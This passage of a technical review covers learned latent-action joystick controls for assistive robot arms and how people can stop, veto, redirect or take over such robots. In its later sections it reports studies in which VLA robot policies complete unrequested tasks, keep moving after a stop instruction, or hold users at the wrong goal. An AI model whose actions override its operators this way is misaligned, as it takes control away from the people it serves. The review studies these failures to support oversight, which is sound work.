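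The objects mattered in a different way in an experiment at Virginia Tech. Mehta, Parekh and Losey (2021), in *Learning Latent Actions without Human Demonstrations*, wanted to spare disabled users the need for a caregiver to demonstrate each task. Their robot first explored a simulated room and learned from a reward of roughly this form:

r = log‖o − oₖ‖ − d

Here o is the current arrangement of the objects, oₖ is its k-th nearest neighbour among the arrangements in the robot's recent memory, and d is the distance from the robot's hand to the nearest object. The reward was high when the robot's hand was near an object and the robot had changed the scene in a new way. An autoencoder then compressed the learned motions.

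In four tasks, a computer program that chose the best possible input at each step got closer to the goal with this decoder than with one trained on motions that people had demonstrated by guiding the arm by hand. Ten people then used the decoder to clear a table, pull a bowl towards them, pour from a container and throw the container away. They finished sooner and changed the joystick's direction less often than with the standard controls. The survey was inconclusive, as participants tended to rate the latent controls as more intuitive but did not rate them as easier to use or prefer them overall.

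The robot had also learned to push objects off the table. This earned a high reward because it moved the objects far from where they had been. Mehta and colleagues, whose study *LAMS* cites on users' confusion, believe that such behaviour confused the participants and explains the mixed ratings. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not measure confusion separately. If they are right, people can finish sooner and steer more steadily even when the robot surprises them.

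### When mode switching did better

Przystupa and colleagues ran two experiments in 2023 to compare their state-conditioned linear map with other methods. In the first, 13 people pushed five small objects off a marked area of a table, then picked up a bottle and moved it. PCA worked well for the pushing task, where two fixed directions of joint motion were enough. It was unreliable for the bottle task, because reaching for the bottle and carrying it needed different motions. The linear map, which changes with the state, led to significantly more successes on the bottle task.

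The researchers attributed the conditional autoencoder's low success rate to two problems. It moved the arm when nobody was touching the joystick, and it became unpredictable when people steered the arm away from the positions in the demonstrations. In many of those cases, every push of the joystick seemed to move the robot's hand away from the bottle. With the linear map, people could usually get back by pushing the other way.

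Before the second experiment, the researchers tried to improve the autoencoder by searching through combinations of the loss terms from Li and colleagues and keeping the ones that did best in simulation. Fourteen people then had two minutes to pick up a cup of beans, pour the beans into a bowl and put the cup back. They could pick up the cup with any of the controls but struggled to pour with the autoencoder. They succeeded significantly less often with the autoencoder than with either mode switching or the linear map, and they reported a heavier workload with it. The linear map and mode switching did not differ significantly, although people using mode switching changed modes about 18 times per attempt.

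In a third experiment, published by Przystupa and colleagues in 2024, 15 participants did a similar pouring task. This time the autoencoder's training penalised motion when the joystick was at rest and unequal responses to opposite pushes. Few significant differences remained between the controls, with none in workload scores and only two in the survey comparisons. But everyone used mode switching first, to get used to the joystick, so they had more practice by the time they used the learned controls. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the learned controls than about how they compare with mode switching.

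The researchers had explained how the arm's motions came from demonstrations and had shown participants videos of them. People still tended to push straight towards the next container, even where a less direct path would have given them a better chance of success. They apparently continued to expect the hand to go where they pushed.

### Why the results conflict

The apple pie experiment and the 2023 pouring experiment are the most useful pair to compare because they had opposite results, even though both involved pouring and the robot added no assistance of its own in either.

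| | Losey and colleagues, apple pie | Przystupa and colleagues, pouring |
|---|---|---|
| People | 11 | 14 |
| Learned controls | Conditional VAE | Conditional autoencoder with two extra loss terms |
| Training data | Under 7 minutes of demonstrations | 8 demonstrations, 5,200 recorded state-action pairs |
| Joystick directions | Researchers aligned the axes and supplied a labelled sheet | Joystick axes fed straight into the decoder |
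| Standard controls | Two joysticks, two modes | One joystick, three modes |
| Practice | Each part of the recipe once | Four two-minute trials |
| Main measure | Time to finish | Success within two minutes |
| Outcome for the autoencoder | Faster than the standard controls | Fewer successes than mode switching |

Przystupa and colleagues suggest that earlier systems may have included fixes for the autoencoder's weaknesses, such as a dead zone for very small pushes, but they did not test this. A dead zone would not help someone who had steered the robot into unfamiliar positions. Shared autonomy could explain part of the success in the eating experiment and the case study, but not the success with the marshmallows or the pie.

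The training data are a more likely explanation. In the 2024 experiment, the autoencoder learned a usable mapping only after the researchers combined three sets of demonstrations, while the other learned controls generally worked with any one of the three. If the recordings in the pouring experiment used the robot's control rate of 40 updates a second, the 5,200 pairs would amount to a little over two minutes of motion, far less than seven minutes, and the autoencoder may have had too little data to learn from.

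Practice probably mattered too. In eight minutes with one short task, users can memorise a sequence of modes, which helps mode switching, while the pie task was longer and had more sequences to remember. The ranking can also depend on the measure. A controller that is quick on most attempts but occasionally leaves the user stuck could have a good average time but a low success rate within a time limit.

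Finally, the researchers in each laboratory knew their own method best, and in both studies that method came first or tied for first. Przystupa and colleagues gave the autoencoder a fair chance by choosing its loss terms through a systematic search, but they had no comparable way to choose how the joystick's directions should feel to a person.

The difference between the laboratories' results is most likely due to both the amount of data and the help that the Stanford users had in learning the directions. This fits the 2024 result, in which the autoencoder's disadvantage largely disappeared once it had more data and behaved better under opposite pushes. Settling the matter would take an experiment that used the same demonstrations, the same joystick alignment and both tasks. Both laboratories saw users lose control of a conditional autoencoder when the arm left the states covered by the demonstrations.

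### Automatic mode switching

The main complaint about mode switching is the switching itself, so another approach is to keep the fixed axes and let software choose among them. *LAMS* uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, a large language model, to do this. The system describes the positions of the hand and the objects in words, and the model picks what each of the four joystick directions should do. "Left", for example, can mean move left, turn left or roll left. A screen shows the current choices, and the user can press a button to change a wrong one. After each correction, a language model writes rules that guide the system's later choices, even within the same attempt.

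In 2025, ten people tested LAMS by pouring from a bottle and putting a book on a shelf, three times each. By the third attempt, they switched modes manually an average of 3.9 times for the bottle and 3.3 times for the book, which was 71% and 64% less than with ordinary mode switching. Most preferred LAMS. The two counts are not quite equivalent, because one press changes the whole joystick in the ordinary system but only a single direction in LAMS. The language model often confused turning with rolling. It offered the right motion 40% of the time when people needed a turn and 50% when they needed a roll. Newer language models may do better.

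Every direction has a name that describes the motion wherever the arm is, which is a great advantage over a latent space for someone who has to predict the arm. Two features reduce this advantage. The model chooses the meaning of each direction separately, so "left" can move the hand while "right" rolls it, and pushing the opposite way then doesn't undo a mistake. The system also reconsiders the meanings whenever the user pauses for 1.5 seconds, so a person who stops to think may return to different controls, although the screen highlights any change in blue.

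In interviews, participants said most of their confusion came from the model's wrong choices. Some preferred manual mode switching because, after repeating a task, they had memorised the best sequence of modes. The experiment did not test latent actions, so it does not show whether people would predict them better than the replacement for manual switching that it did test.

### Whether finishing faster means predicting better

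People may have been faster without knowing what the arm would do. A user who watches the arm can correct a wrong expectation as soon as the arm moves unexpectedly, and may lose little time doing so.

Suppose the target is 30 cm to the side and 30 cm up, and mode switching requires a separate mode for each direction. The hand travels 60 cm and always moves as the user expects. Now suppose a latent controller allows diagonal motion, but the hand always heads 40 degrees away from where the user expects. Each forecast is then wrong by 2·sin(20°), or 68%, of the expected movement. If the user keeps aiming at the target, though, the hand still approaches it at cos(40°), or 77%, of its speed. The straight-line distance is 42 cm, so the hand travels about 55 cm. At the same hand speed, the user with the latent controller arrives first despite the poor forecasts, even if changing modes takes no time.

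The example assumes open space. Near a glass or a person's face, a movement 40 degrees off course could do harm before the user could correct it. Task times measured in open space may therefore not reflect the errors that matter most for safety.

Speed depends on much more than whether the user can predict the robot's movements. LAMS does not analyse completion times, on the grounds that attention and familiarity with the task would largely determine them. A mapping that keeps the fork above the plate, or a robot that steers itself towards the food, saves time whether or not the user can foresee each movement.

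Asking people to forecast a motion would be a more direct test. Participants never had to do this in the experiments by Losey, Li, Mehta, Przystupa and their colleagues, or in the test of *LAMS*. Li and colleagues came closest by asking people which push they would like to use, but someone might answer confidently without knowing what that push would do under the current controls.

A suitable experiment would stop the arm, show the participant the direction and strength of a push, and ask them to place a virtual gripper where the real one will be one second later. The arm would then make the movement, and the researchers would compute the relative error e. Some trials should show no push, to test whether people expect the arm to drift. If the participant expects no movement, computing e would mean dividing by zero, so the researchers would also need to record how far off the prediction was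 in centimetres, and to record errors in tilt separately.

The starting positions matter as much as the scoring. Some should be close to the demonstrations and others well outside them. Some pairs should have the hand in the same place but the elbow at a different angle, a difference users may overlook. Longer pushes would show whether people can follow a mapping that changes during the movement. Participants should rate their confidence, since an operator who knows when a forecast is unreliable can at least slow down.

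The same people would use a conditional autoencoder, a state-conditioned linear map and mode switching, in varied order. With each, they would make forecasts before practice, after five minutes of it and again on another day, and would also drive the arm through a timed task. If latent actions were faster and people forecast them as well as they did mode switching, that would give some support to inferring predictability from speed. If the forecasts were much worse despite the faster times, something other than better prediction must have saved the time. Testing whether the people who forecast best are also the fastest would take more participants than these studies had. With ten people, a correlation has to reach about 0.63 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and with forty about 0.31.

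One objection is that skilled operators may know how to steer without being able to mark a position on a screen. The experiment could therefore also show participants two short animations and ask which one the push will produce. People who drove well but failed both kinds of question would be correcting mistakes rather than predicting the arm's motion, and could manage the arm as long as they had time to see and reverse each mistake.

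## Stopping and correcting a robot whose commands pass through a latent space

Besides reversing a mistake with the joystick, a person who sees a robot going wrong may want to stop it, which ends all motion whatever its cause. They may want to veto one proposed action, which leaves the robot free to propose another. They may want to redirect the robot's skills to a different goal, or take over and command the arm directly, with no learned decoder in between.

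A person whose only channel is the latent action z cannot take over, because every command goes through the decoder, which leaves most joint motions out of reach at any given moment. Letting go of the stick stops the arm only if the decoder has no drift and the robot adds no motion of its own. Redirecting the arm requires a push that moves it towards the new goal from its current state. Refusing is harder to define, because a joystick system doesn't pause to propose a motion, so the person can only push against one that has already begun. Shared autonomy makes all four more difficult, because the robot adds its own motion and may also change the effect of each push.

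### How the robot's guess enters the motion

Jeon, Losey and Sadigh (2020), in *Shared Autonomy with Learned Latent Actions*, developed the method behind the eating study with tofu and marshmallows. The robot has a list of possible goals, such as the plates within reach, and a belief b(g), which is the probability that the user wants goal g. Each goal is a set of joint positions, so g − s is the movement that would take the arm there. At every time step, the following happens:

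1. The user pushes the stick, which sets z.
2. The decoder turns the push into joint velocities φ(z, c). The context c now contains both the state s and the belief b.
3. The robot computes its assistance, aᵣ = Σ b(g)(g − s), a pull towards each goal in proportion to its probability.
4. The robot blends the two and moves: a = (1 − α)φ(z, c) + α Σ b(g)(g − s).
5. The robot updates its belief by Bayes' rule, b′(g) ∝ P(φ(z, c) | s, g) · b(g). The first factor is the probability that someone who wanted g would have commanded the decoded action φ(z, c).

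The robot's belief about what a person wants can settle quickly. Suppose there are two cups, and a command to move right is three times as likely from someone who wants the right-hand cup as from someone who wants the left-hand one. One such command raises the robot's belief that the person wants the right-hand cup from 0.5 to 0.75, and a second raises it to 0.9. If the person then changes their mind, they need two equally clear commands to move left just to return the robot to even odds.

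Feeding the robot's belief about the goal into the decoder lets a two-axis joystick control different motions as that belief changes. While the robot is unsure of the goal, pushing left or right chooses between plates. Once it is confident, the same pushes adjust the fork's angle at the chosen plate. Jeon and colleagues intended this change because a small latent space cannot represent every useful motion at once.

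### What the convergence condition guarantees

Jeon and colleagues also asked when the assistance is sure to bring the arm to the user's goal, g*. Let e = g* − s be the remaining distance and direction. For α = 0.5, they show that the distance shrinks whenever

b(g*) · ‖e‖ > σₕ + (1 − b(g*)) · σᵣ

Here σₕ is an upper limit on the size of the decoder's output, and σᵣ is the distance to the farthest of the other goals. The left side is the pull towards g*, and the right side is the most that the user's pushes and the other goals could oppose it. As the belief in g* approaches 1, the condition reduces to ‖e‖ > σₕ, so the arm keeps approaching until it is within about σₕ of the goal.

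This holds however badly the person steers, because the proof treats their input as a disturbance of limited size. That is useful for someone with an unsteady hand. In tests on a real robot arm with simulated users, the task took 45% longer without the assistance for a user who often pushed imprecisely and 30% longer for one who rarely did.

But the derivation doesn't depend on g* being the goal the person wants. The same inequality holds for any other goal on the list, so if the robot believes strongly enough in the wrong cup, the arm is guaranteed to approach that cup. A small limit σₕ also keeps the arm close to the goal but leaves the user too weak to pull the arm away. Jeon and colleagues recognised this conflict and concluded that the user must always have sufficiently large actions towards the goal they prefer.

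### When the user changes their mind

One experiment simulated people who changed their minds, to test whether a user could escape from a wrong goal. Two coffee cups stood in front of the arm, and the user had a single latent number for choosing both a cup and a grasp, anywhere from the top of the cup to its side. The simulated users deliberately headed for the wrong cup for a set number of time steps, then tried to reach the right one with nearly perfect steering. The experiment used both a simulated five-joint arm and a real seven-joint one.

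When the decoder was trained only to reconstruct demonstrations, users who changed their minds late could not steer the robot away from the wrong cup. By then the robot was confident about that cup, and changing the latent number z only adjusted the grasp, so no value of z led to the other cup. The demonstrations probably explain this. The robot had computed its belief along each recorded path, and a path straight to one cup contains no example of the arm moving to the other cup while the robot is confident about the first, so imitating these paths does not train the decoder to produce that motion.

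The remedy was an extra term in the training loss. For each context c, the designer scores how well each latent action expresses an intention to go to each goal, adds up the scores over all latent actions, and scales the totals to sum to 1:

p(g) ∝ Σ η(g, c, z), summed over z

If p(g) is close to 1 for one goal, nearly every push leads there. The loss becomes

L = ‖a − φ(z, c)‖² + λ Σ p(g) log p(g)

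The added sum is the negative of the Shannon entropy, which measures how evenly p spreads over the goals. With two cups, the sum equals 0 when every push leads to one cup, −0.33 when the split is 90 to 10, and −0.69 when it is even. Training lowers the loss, so it favours decoders that keep both cups available. With this term, simulated users could switch cups even after the robot had become confident. It also helped simulated users who began with random pushes and improved with practice, probably because a beginner's early pushes often make the robot confident in the wrong goal.

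That is good evidence that the missing latent caused the trap, since restoring the latent removed it. It is weaker evidence about real people, because the simulated users steered almost perfectly from the moment they changed their minds, whereas a person would first have to work out which push leads away. The students who made the dessert moved from plate to plate with assistance on, but they followed a known sequence, and nobody measured how fast they could abandon a plate halfway.

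Redirecting the arm to an object that was absent from training is harder still. When the experimenters added a new cup, the simulated users could at first reach only the old one. They could reach the new cup once the system translated the robot's situation into an equivalent one at the old cup, decoded the user's push there, and translated the result back. The remaining error was about 11% of the distance between the two cups, so it grew as the new cup was placed farther from the old one.

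### Pushing against the assistance

A latent that points towards the right goal may still be too weak. Consider a robot that moves along a line. It stands at 0, the user wants to go to −1, and the robot has a belief of 0.9 that the user wants +1. The assistance is

aᵣ = 0.9 · (1 − 0) + 0.1 · (−1 − 0) = 0.8

With α = 0.5, the assistance contributes +0.4 to the motion. Suppose the decoder's output in this state never exceeds 0.3 in magnitude. The strongest push to the left then contributes −0.15, and the robot still moves right at 0.25. If the user lets go of the stick, the robot moves right faster, at 0.4. If the belief stays at 0.9 and the user keeps pushing left, the robot comes to rest at +0.5, halfway to the wrong goal. Substituting +1 for g* in the convergence condition gives the same answer, because the inequality holds at every point up to +0.5.

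The decoder would have to produce −0.8 to hold the robot still at 0, and a stronger left push to turn it around. Lowering α would also help, because below about 0.27 the strongest left push outweighs the assistance. The entropy term might not solve the problem by itself, because the decoder in this example already has a latent that points left. If the score η measures only direction, a leftward motion too weak to overcome the assistance could still meet the training objective.

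Each push also changes the robot's belief about what the user wants, which gives the user another way to correct it. If a push to the left is three times as likely from someone who wants −1 as from someone who wants +1, the belief in +1 falls to 0.75 after one push and 0.5 after two, at which point the user's push decides the direction. How well this works depends on what the robot uses as evidence. In the 2021 article, Losey and colleagues update the belief from the push itself, whereas the 2020 algorithm updates it from the decoded action. Under the 2020 algorithm, if the decoder can't produce a leftward action, a push to the left gives the robot little evidence that the user wants to go left.

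In either case, the robot keeps moving the wrong way until the belief has changed enough, so steering cannot block the motion at the outset. A separate stop can do this by setting the final velocity to zero after the blend.

People do sometimes push against a robot's assistance. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) had ten people grasp objects with two types of assistance. One type waited until the robot was confident of the goal, while the other helped from the start, towards all the likely goals at once. People finished sooner with the constant assistance but felt less in control, and one commented, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own". Recordings of those who preferred the later assistance showed them often pushing against the constant kind. Their joysticks controlled fixed axes, so they could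 always push in the opposite direction, which may not be possible in a latent space.

### Changing what the joystick does by speaking

A user can also redirect a robot by changing what the joystick does. In *No, to the Right*, Cui, Karamcheti and colleagues (2023) built a system that includes the user's words in the decoder's context. An instruction such as "pick up the book and insert it into the bookshelf" produces one set of joystick controls. If the book ends up at the wrong angle, the user can say "tilt down a little bit", and the joystick then controls the tilt. A button cancels the latest correction and restores the previous controls.

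The decoder is a linear map that depends on the situation, like those Przystupa and colleagues studied, and the robot adds no assistance. Releasing the stick therefore stops the arm. For simple directions such as "to the left", the system also ignores the positions of the arm and the objects, so the controls are the same everywhere.

Twelve students each tried three setups: this system, a version that accepted only the opening instruction, and a robot that carried out the instruction by itself. They grasped objects, moved them and finished whole tasks significantly more often when they could make corrections. With only the opening instruction, they typically reached a drawer but could not line up the gripper with its small knob, and had no way to recover. The autonomous robot gave them no control during the task, and in one recorded attempt it knocked over a cup.

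The corrections had limits that matter for oversight. The system interpreted each remark on its own, so it could not handle "undo that" or "no, the other way", which people naturally say when a robot surprises them. It also replaced each remark with the most similar one from its training data. This made it less sensitive to small differences in wording, but an unfamiliar remark still selected some familiar set of controls. Some participants soon stopped using the controls meant for the whole task and made one correction after another, moving along one axis at a time. Cui and colleagues regard this as overuse. It also suggests that people who need precision will accept slower controls if each direction has a clear meaning.

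### Where a veto should act

A designer who wants to give a person or a safety program a veto has to decide where it acts. It could block certain latent actions before decoding, or it could block the command that the decoder and the assistance produce. The case for blocking the final command has four premises:

1. Whether a movement does harm depends on what the robot does in its surroundings, and the code that led to the movement matters only through that.
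2. With a conditional decoder, one code produces different movements in different states. A rule such as "never let z₁ exceed 0.5" would forbid stabbing in one place and pouring in another.
3. The decoder may not be the only source of motion. In the one-dimensional example, blocking the user's push to the left would raise the robot's speed towards the wrong goal from 0.25 to 0.4.
4. Zero velocity means the same thing in every state, while there may be no latent action that keeps the robot still. In the example, none does.

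The veto should therefore come after decoding and blending, and the command it substitutes should not pass through the decoder. The second premise would fail for a decoder that ignored the state and used only a few codes, each with a single well-tested effect, and banning a code could then be sensible. Most of the systems described so far do not work this way, and one latent action can produce many different motions.

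A person can veto the robot's final command without having to read the seven joint velocities in it, which nobody could judge for safety by eye. Software can calculate where the command would take the arm and display the path. The display should show the whole arm, because the hand's path alone would leave out the elbow. Alternatively, an automatic filter can check the command against limits on speed and distance. A person pressing a stop button needs only a view of the robot and enough time.

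Time is a more serious difficulty. Many autonomous policies produce a chunk, a short sequence of actions that the robot carries out before the policy receives new camera images. OpenVLA-OFT, a widely used VLA policy, executes eight actions per chunk, which would take 0.4 seconds at 20 actions a second. A person could not approve each chunk without greatly slowing the robot, so a veto will usually have to interrupt a movement that has already begun. The controller must therefore be able to discard the rest of a chunk, which is easy if the check applies to each action just before it reaches the motors. Shorter chunks also help. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) points out that designers usually fix the number of actions by hand, although the later ones may no longer fit what the cameras show. It proposes ending a chunk early when the model's attention to the scene becomes scattered. This would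 give the policy fresh information sooner, though not necessarily when a person wants to intervene.

Setting the velocity to zero may also be the wrong response. If a robot is pouring from a bottle, freezing its joints leaves the bottle tilted and the liquid running. A veto therefore needs a fallback that suits the task, such as turning the bottle upright before stopping, and someone has to design and test that fallback.

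Vetoing one proposed action doesn't ensure that the next will be better. If a policy always gives the same output for the same input, and the robot stays where it is after a veto, the policy will propose the same action again, so repeated vetoes keep the robot stopped. To get a different action, the person has to take over or change the policy's input, by giving a new instruction or by steering.

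### Taking over, and what it costs

In direct control, the joystick moves the robot's hand along fixed axes and the person chooses every movement. *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies* (2021) contrasts this with shared control, in which the robot infers what the person intends and acts on that estimate. Direct control does not depend on the training data or the robot's estimate, so the person can still use it when the learned controls fail.

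When a task is one the decoder has never seen, Losey and colleagues have the user switch to direct control and complete it, and the robot adds the recording to its training data. They mention two unsolved problems: knowing when there are enough new data, and keeping the retraining from damaging latent actions that the user already knows. The second problem would also make prediction harder, because the same input could produce a different movement after retraining.

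Direct control takes more effort and time. The two disabled men who made the dessert from home were much slower with it than with latent actions and assistance. In Javdani and colleagues' second experiment, 23 non-disabled people positioned a fork above a piece of food, using direct control with three modes, the two types of assistance, or a robot that acted alone. They picked up the intended piece significantly more often with constant assistance than with direct control. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025), a review, describes a similar general trade-off in which too little autonomy increases the user's workload and too much weakens their sense of control.

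Taking over with a two-axis joystick is slow in an emergency. Before making any useful movement, the person must notice the problem, switch to direct control, remember which mode is active and perhaps change it. Someone who has used latent actions for months may also be out of practice with direct control. If the robot can hold its position without harm, it is safer to stop it first and then take over.

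### Steering a policy through its action tokens

A person can steer an autonomous robot only if its designer provides a control for doing so. *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention* (Chan and Kao, 2026) adds one to π₀-FAST, a VLA policy that generates actions one token at a time, as a language model generates text. The tokens describe a chunk of ten time steps. The discrete cosine transform splits the chunk into slow and fast components, and a compression step turns these into tokens, starting with the slow components. The early tokens therefore set the broad direction, and the later ones add detail. The robot must decode these tokens before it can move, as it would with latent actions, but the transform is a known formula rather than a trained network.

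The person presses one of six keys, for left, right, forward, back, up or down. The system converts the keypress into a velocity for the robot's hand, then into joint velocities, and then into tokens. It puts the first few tokens at the start of the policy's sequence, and the policy generates the rest. Because the command begins as a physical direction, the person doesn't have to learn what any token means.

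The person's influence depends on how many tokens are inserted. When the instruction did not specify which of four blocks to pick up, inserting one token brought the robot to the intended block in 38% of trials, and inserting two did so in every trial. Four tokens were just as reliable and six slightly less so, but as the number grew, the robot took less direct paths and often overshot. Replacing later tokens had much less effect on which block the robot chose, though it still picked one up.

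Steering could also correct misinterpreted instructions. For two of the instructions, the policy always picked the wrong object without steering and always picked the right one with it. Inserted tokens made up less than a quarter of the tokens in these trials.

Seven people then used the method on two household tasks. In one, the robot had to put a toy banana in a drawer and close it. Steering raised the policy's success rate from 10% to 72.5% and cut the median time for a successful attempt from 74 to 42 seconds. In the other, the robot had to swap two sponges by way of an empty plate, which requires remembering where each sponge started. The policy has no memory and never completed the swap without steering. Steering raised its average score, which gave credit for each correct move, from 16.7% to 93.8%.

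These gains are large, and the method requires no retraining. They show that a person can redirect such a policy, but the experiment did not compare steering with direct control, so some of the gain may come simply from having a person involved. The policy still generates the rest of the movement after the inserted tokens. This allowed it to close the drawer gently, but it also meant that a person could not rely on the six keys to prevent a movement, and none of them meant "stop". Chan and Kao also note that generating tokens one by one is slow, which makes the method less suitable for tasks where a correction must take effect quickly.

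### Policies that do not hold still

An overseer may not be able to rely on the robot to hold back on its own. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) lists situations in which a robot should decline to act, including when an instruction contradicts itself, requires an ability the robot lacks, or assumes something false about the scene. Current VLA policies often lack even the simpler ability to wait for an instruction.

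Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, tested six trained policies in a simulated kitchen with ten possible tasks. They gave each policy an empty instruction in 200 starting positions and counted it as holding still if it completed no task and its gripper touched nothing and moved less than 5 cm. None of the six ever held still. Five completed an unrequested task in 30.5% to 94% of trials. The sixth completed very few tasks, but it moved to the stove and touched it in almost every trial.

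The likely reason is that the training data contain no examples of waiting. Every demonstration starts with an instruction and ends when the robot has done the task, and some engineers delete the moments when the robot stands still. In further tests on two of the policies, the instruction controlled which task the robot did but not whether it started. Given impossible instructions such as "paint the cabinet red" or "eat the cream cheese", the policies never kept the robot still, and they completed some other task in 61% and 73% of trials.

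Jang and colleagues tried adding the sentence "if no task is given do not move", but it stopped none of the six policies, and three of them completed more unrequested tasks than before. They also retrained one policy on examples of standing still, which ended the unrequested tasks when the instruction was empty or meaningless. But the arm often drifted, and the result varied with the random numbers used in training. In one of the three retrained versions, the arm stayed still in at least 87.5% of trials, and in another it did so in as few as 1%. All three versions still started moving when the instruction named an object that wasn't there.

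The most successful remedy was a gate outside the policy. It compared the policy's first chunk of actions with the chunk the policy would produce for an empty instruction. If the two were nearly the same, this was taken as a sign that the instruction had made no difference, and the gate held the arm still. This worked well for five policies. For the sixth, π₀.₅, the gate blocked 22% of the proper instructions and let through 34% of trials in which the instruction was "xxx".

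Whenever the gate imposed a hold, the arm stayed in place, and the errors came from deciding when to impose one. This supports putting a veto after the policy. However, the hold also opened the gripper, which is harmless before a task begins but would make the robot drop whatever it was carrying during one. The gate decided whether to impose a hold only once, at the start of each trial.

A policy trained to avoid a task may still complete it if the task is already under way. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) reports a test in which an ordinary policy began turning on a stove and then handed control to a policy trained to avoid that task. Some of the trained policies never turned on the stove when they were in control from the start, but did so every time they took over partway through.

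Telling the robot to stop can also fail. *DeRail* (2026) describes a version of OpenVLA-OFT that had been trained on the instruction "remain still". The experimenters let the robot begin a task, then switched to that instruction and discarded the unexecuted part of the current chunk, but the robot still moved substantially. In one example, its hand travelled another 31 cm over the next 100 time steps and ended 24 cm from where it had been at the switch.

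All of these tests took place in simulation or concerned VLA policies in general, and none isolates the effect of a latent action space. A policy that chooses latent actions would probably have the same weakness if its demonstrations also left out waiting and stopping. For any such policy, an instruction to stop is one more input to a learned function, which may output more movement. An emergency stop has to bypass the policy and the decoder and act on the motor commands.

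## Whether a latent action has a stable meaning

An overseer can press an emergency stop without knowing what any latent action stands for, but knowing would help them decide when to press it, because a policy picks its latent action before the robot moves. If one code always meant "tip the gripper forward", an overseer could predict the movement, software could flag it, and investigators could search the robot's logs for that code after a spill.

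### What a stable meaning requires

Let E(z, s) be the visible effect of the latent action z in state s. For z to mean something to an overseer, its effect has to be describable, steady and separable. An effect is describable if a short phrase such as "tip the gripper forward" lets someone predict E(z, s) well enough to act on it. It is steady if the same phrase describes it in every state where the robot operates. When z contains several numbers, their effects are separable if changing one number changes only one thing the overseer cares about.

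Steadiness is a stronger property than consistency, which only compares nearby states. A joystick mapping that turns gradually as the hand travels is consistent, but an input that first moved the hand right can end up moving it left. Steadiness also depends on the phrase used to describe the action. If an action moves the hand around a circle, "further round" can describe it the whole way, but "right" cannot.

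A washbasin with a hot tap and a cold tap illustrates separability. It offers the same water as a shower with one dial for temperature and another for flow, but each tap changes both. Training an autoencoder does little to favour dials over taps. Take a linear decoder a = Bz and any invertible matrix R. Then

Bz = (BR)(R⁻¹z)

A second decoder BR, used with the scrambled codes R⁻¹z, produces the same actions and therefore has the same reconstruction error, even if each of its axes mixes several effects.

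### Separate axes in action-encoded latents

In the simulated task with circular motions, Losey and colleagues found that giving the decoder the state increased the angle between the two axes from 27 to 72 degrees, much closer to a right angle. Adding the KL term made less difference, increasing the angle from 27 to 34 degrees without the state and from 72 to 74 with it. The state probably matters because moving "further round" takes different joint velocities at each point of the circle, and a decoder without the state outputs the same velocities everywhere for a given latent action.

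A small angle between the axes makes the controls awkward to use as well as hard to name. Suppose one unit on either axis moves the hand 1 cm. If the axes are 27 degrees apart, moving the hand 1 cm at right angles to the first axis takes 2.2 units on the second axis and almost 2 units backwards on the first, because the two pushes mostly cancel. At 72 degrees, the same movement takes about 1.05 units on the second axis and 0.3 units backwards on the first.

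Two axes at right angles can still be hard to describe, because both might run diagonally and move the hand around a circle and outwards at the same time. In the example Losey and colleagues illustrate, the axes of a conditional VAE ran along and across the circle. The loss did not require this alignment, so it may not happen with other data. The angles also varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 9 to 12 degrees even when the decoder received the state, so retraining a robot could change what its axes do.

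In another of their simulations, the latent action came closer to having a stable meaning. A single latent number controlled two arms that held a box and turned it about a fixed point. Positive values turned the box anticlockwise, and the relation between the number and the rotation was almost perfectly linear (R² = 0.996 for the conditional VAE). "Turn the box" therefore described the latent well in the states they tested. But the demonstrations contained only one kind of motion, so the number had little else to encode.

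Losey and colleagues warn that an axis may have no meaning that people can name. This warning matters more for recordings from a kitchen, because they contain many kinds of motion. In the apple pie experiment, the researchers assigned the meanings on the labelled sheet after training.

### When a video latent records the background

A latent inferred from video has a further problem, because its training data do not identify which changes the agent caused. Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, studied this with a model simple enough to solve exactly. They represent a frame as a list of numbers o and write the next frame as

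o′ = o + q + ε

Here q = Xa is the change caused by the agent's action a, and ε is every other change. The inverse and forward models are linear:

z = Co + Do′

ô′ = Ao + Bz

Training adjusts the matrices A, B, C and D to bring the prediction ô′ close to o′. If the changes are uncorrelated with the current frame, the forward model can carry the old frame over through A, and the loss reduces to

L = E‖(BD − I)(q + ε)‖²

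This is principal component analysis applied to q + ε. The latent has only a few numbers, so it keeps the directions in which the frames change most. The loss contains the two kinds of change only as a sum, so it has no term that favours changes the agent caused.

When nothing else moves, ε is zero, and a latent with as many dimensions as the action captures all the information about the action without any labels. This helps explain why the method works in simple games. Training still doesn't determine the latent's axes, because BD equals (BR)(R⁻¹D) for any invertible R. It could recover the right set of movements but make each latent axis a mixture of the action's original axes.

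Noise of equal strength in every direction, such as sensor noise, does little harm because it adds the same variance to each direction and so doesn't change their ranking. In simulation, the latent still captured the action when this noise was half as strong as the signal.

Other agents moving in the scene are a more serious problem. Zhang and colleagues simulated eight dimensions of action and eight of outside change. The latent captured the action first when the outside changes were half as large as those the action caused, but it captured the outside changes first when they were twice as large. In the second case, no latent size excluded them. In a kitchen video, someone walking past changes much more of the image than a closing gripper does, so a latent learned from such footage could mostly encode the passer-by's movement.

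Skilled demonstrations can also make a latent's meaning unstable. If the gripper in the training videos closes every time it reaches a cup, the forward model can predict the closing from the current frame alone, so the latent needs to encode only departures from the usual behaviour. A latent could then mean "act as usual", and the usual action changes from scene to scene. In simulation, the latent held less information about the action as the demonstrator became more predictable, so Zhang and colleagues recommend collecting more varied behaviour.

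The latent can also contain part of the current frame, because the forward model can subtract that part through A. The code for "nothing changes" would then differ between scenes. One remedy is to add the same random disturbance to both of the inverse model's input frames and a different one to the forward model's frame. In the linear model, the best solution then has C = −D, so z = 0 in any scene when the frame doesn't change.

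In the simulation, action labels on 1% of the data were enough for the latent to encode the action even when the outside changes were large. The supporting proof assumes that the outside changes do not overlap with the effects of the action. That assumption might hold if a person walks past behind the table, but not if they push the same cup as the robot.

Real networks are not linear, and the effects of real actions do not simply add to a frame. So the analysis is better evidence of what the prediction loss permits than of how often large models fail.

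### Clusters in video games

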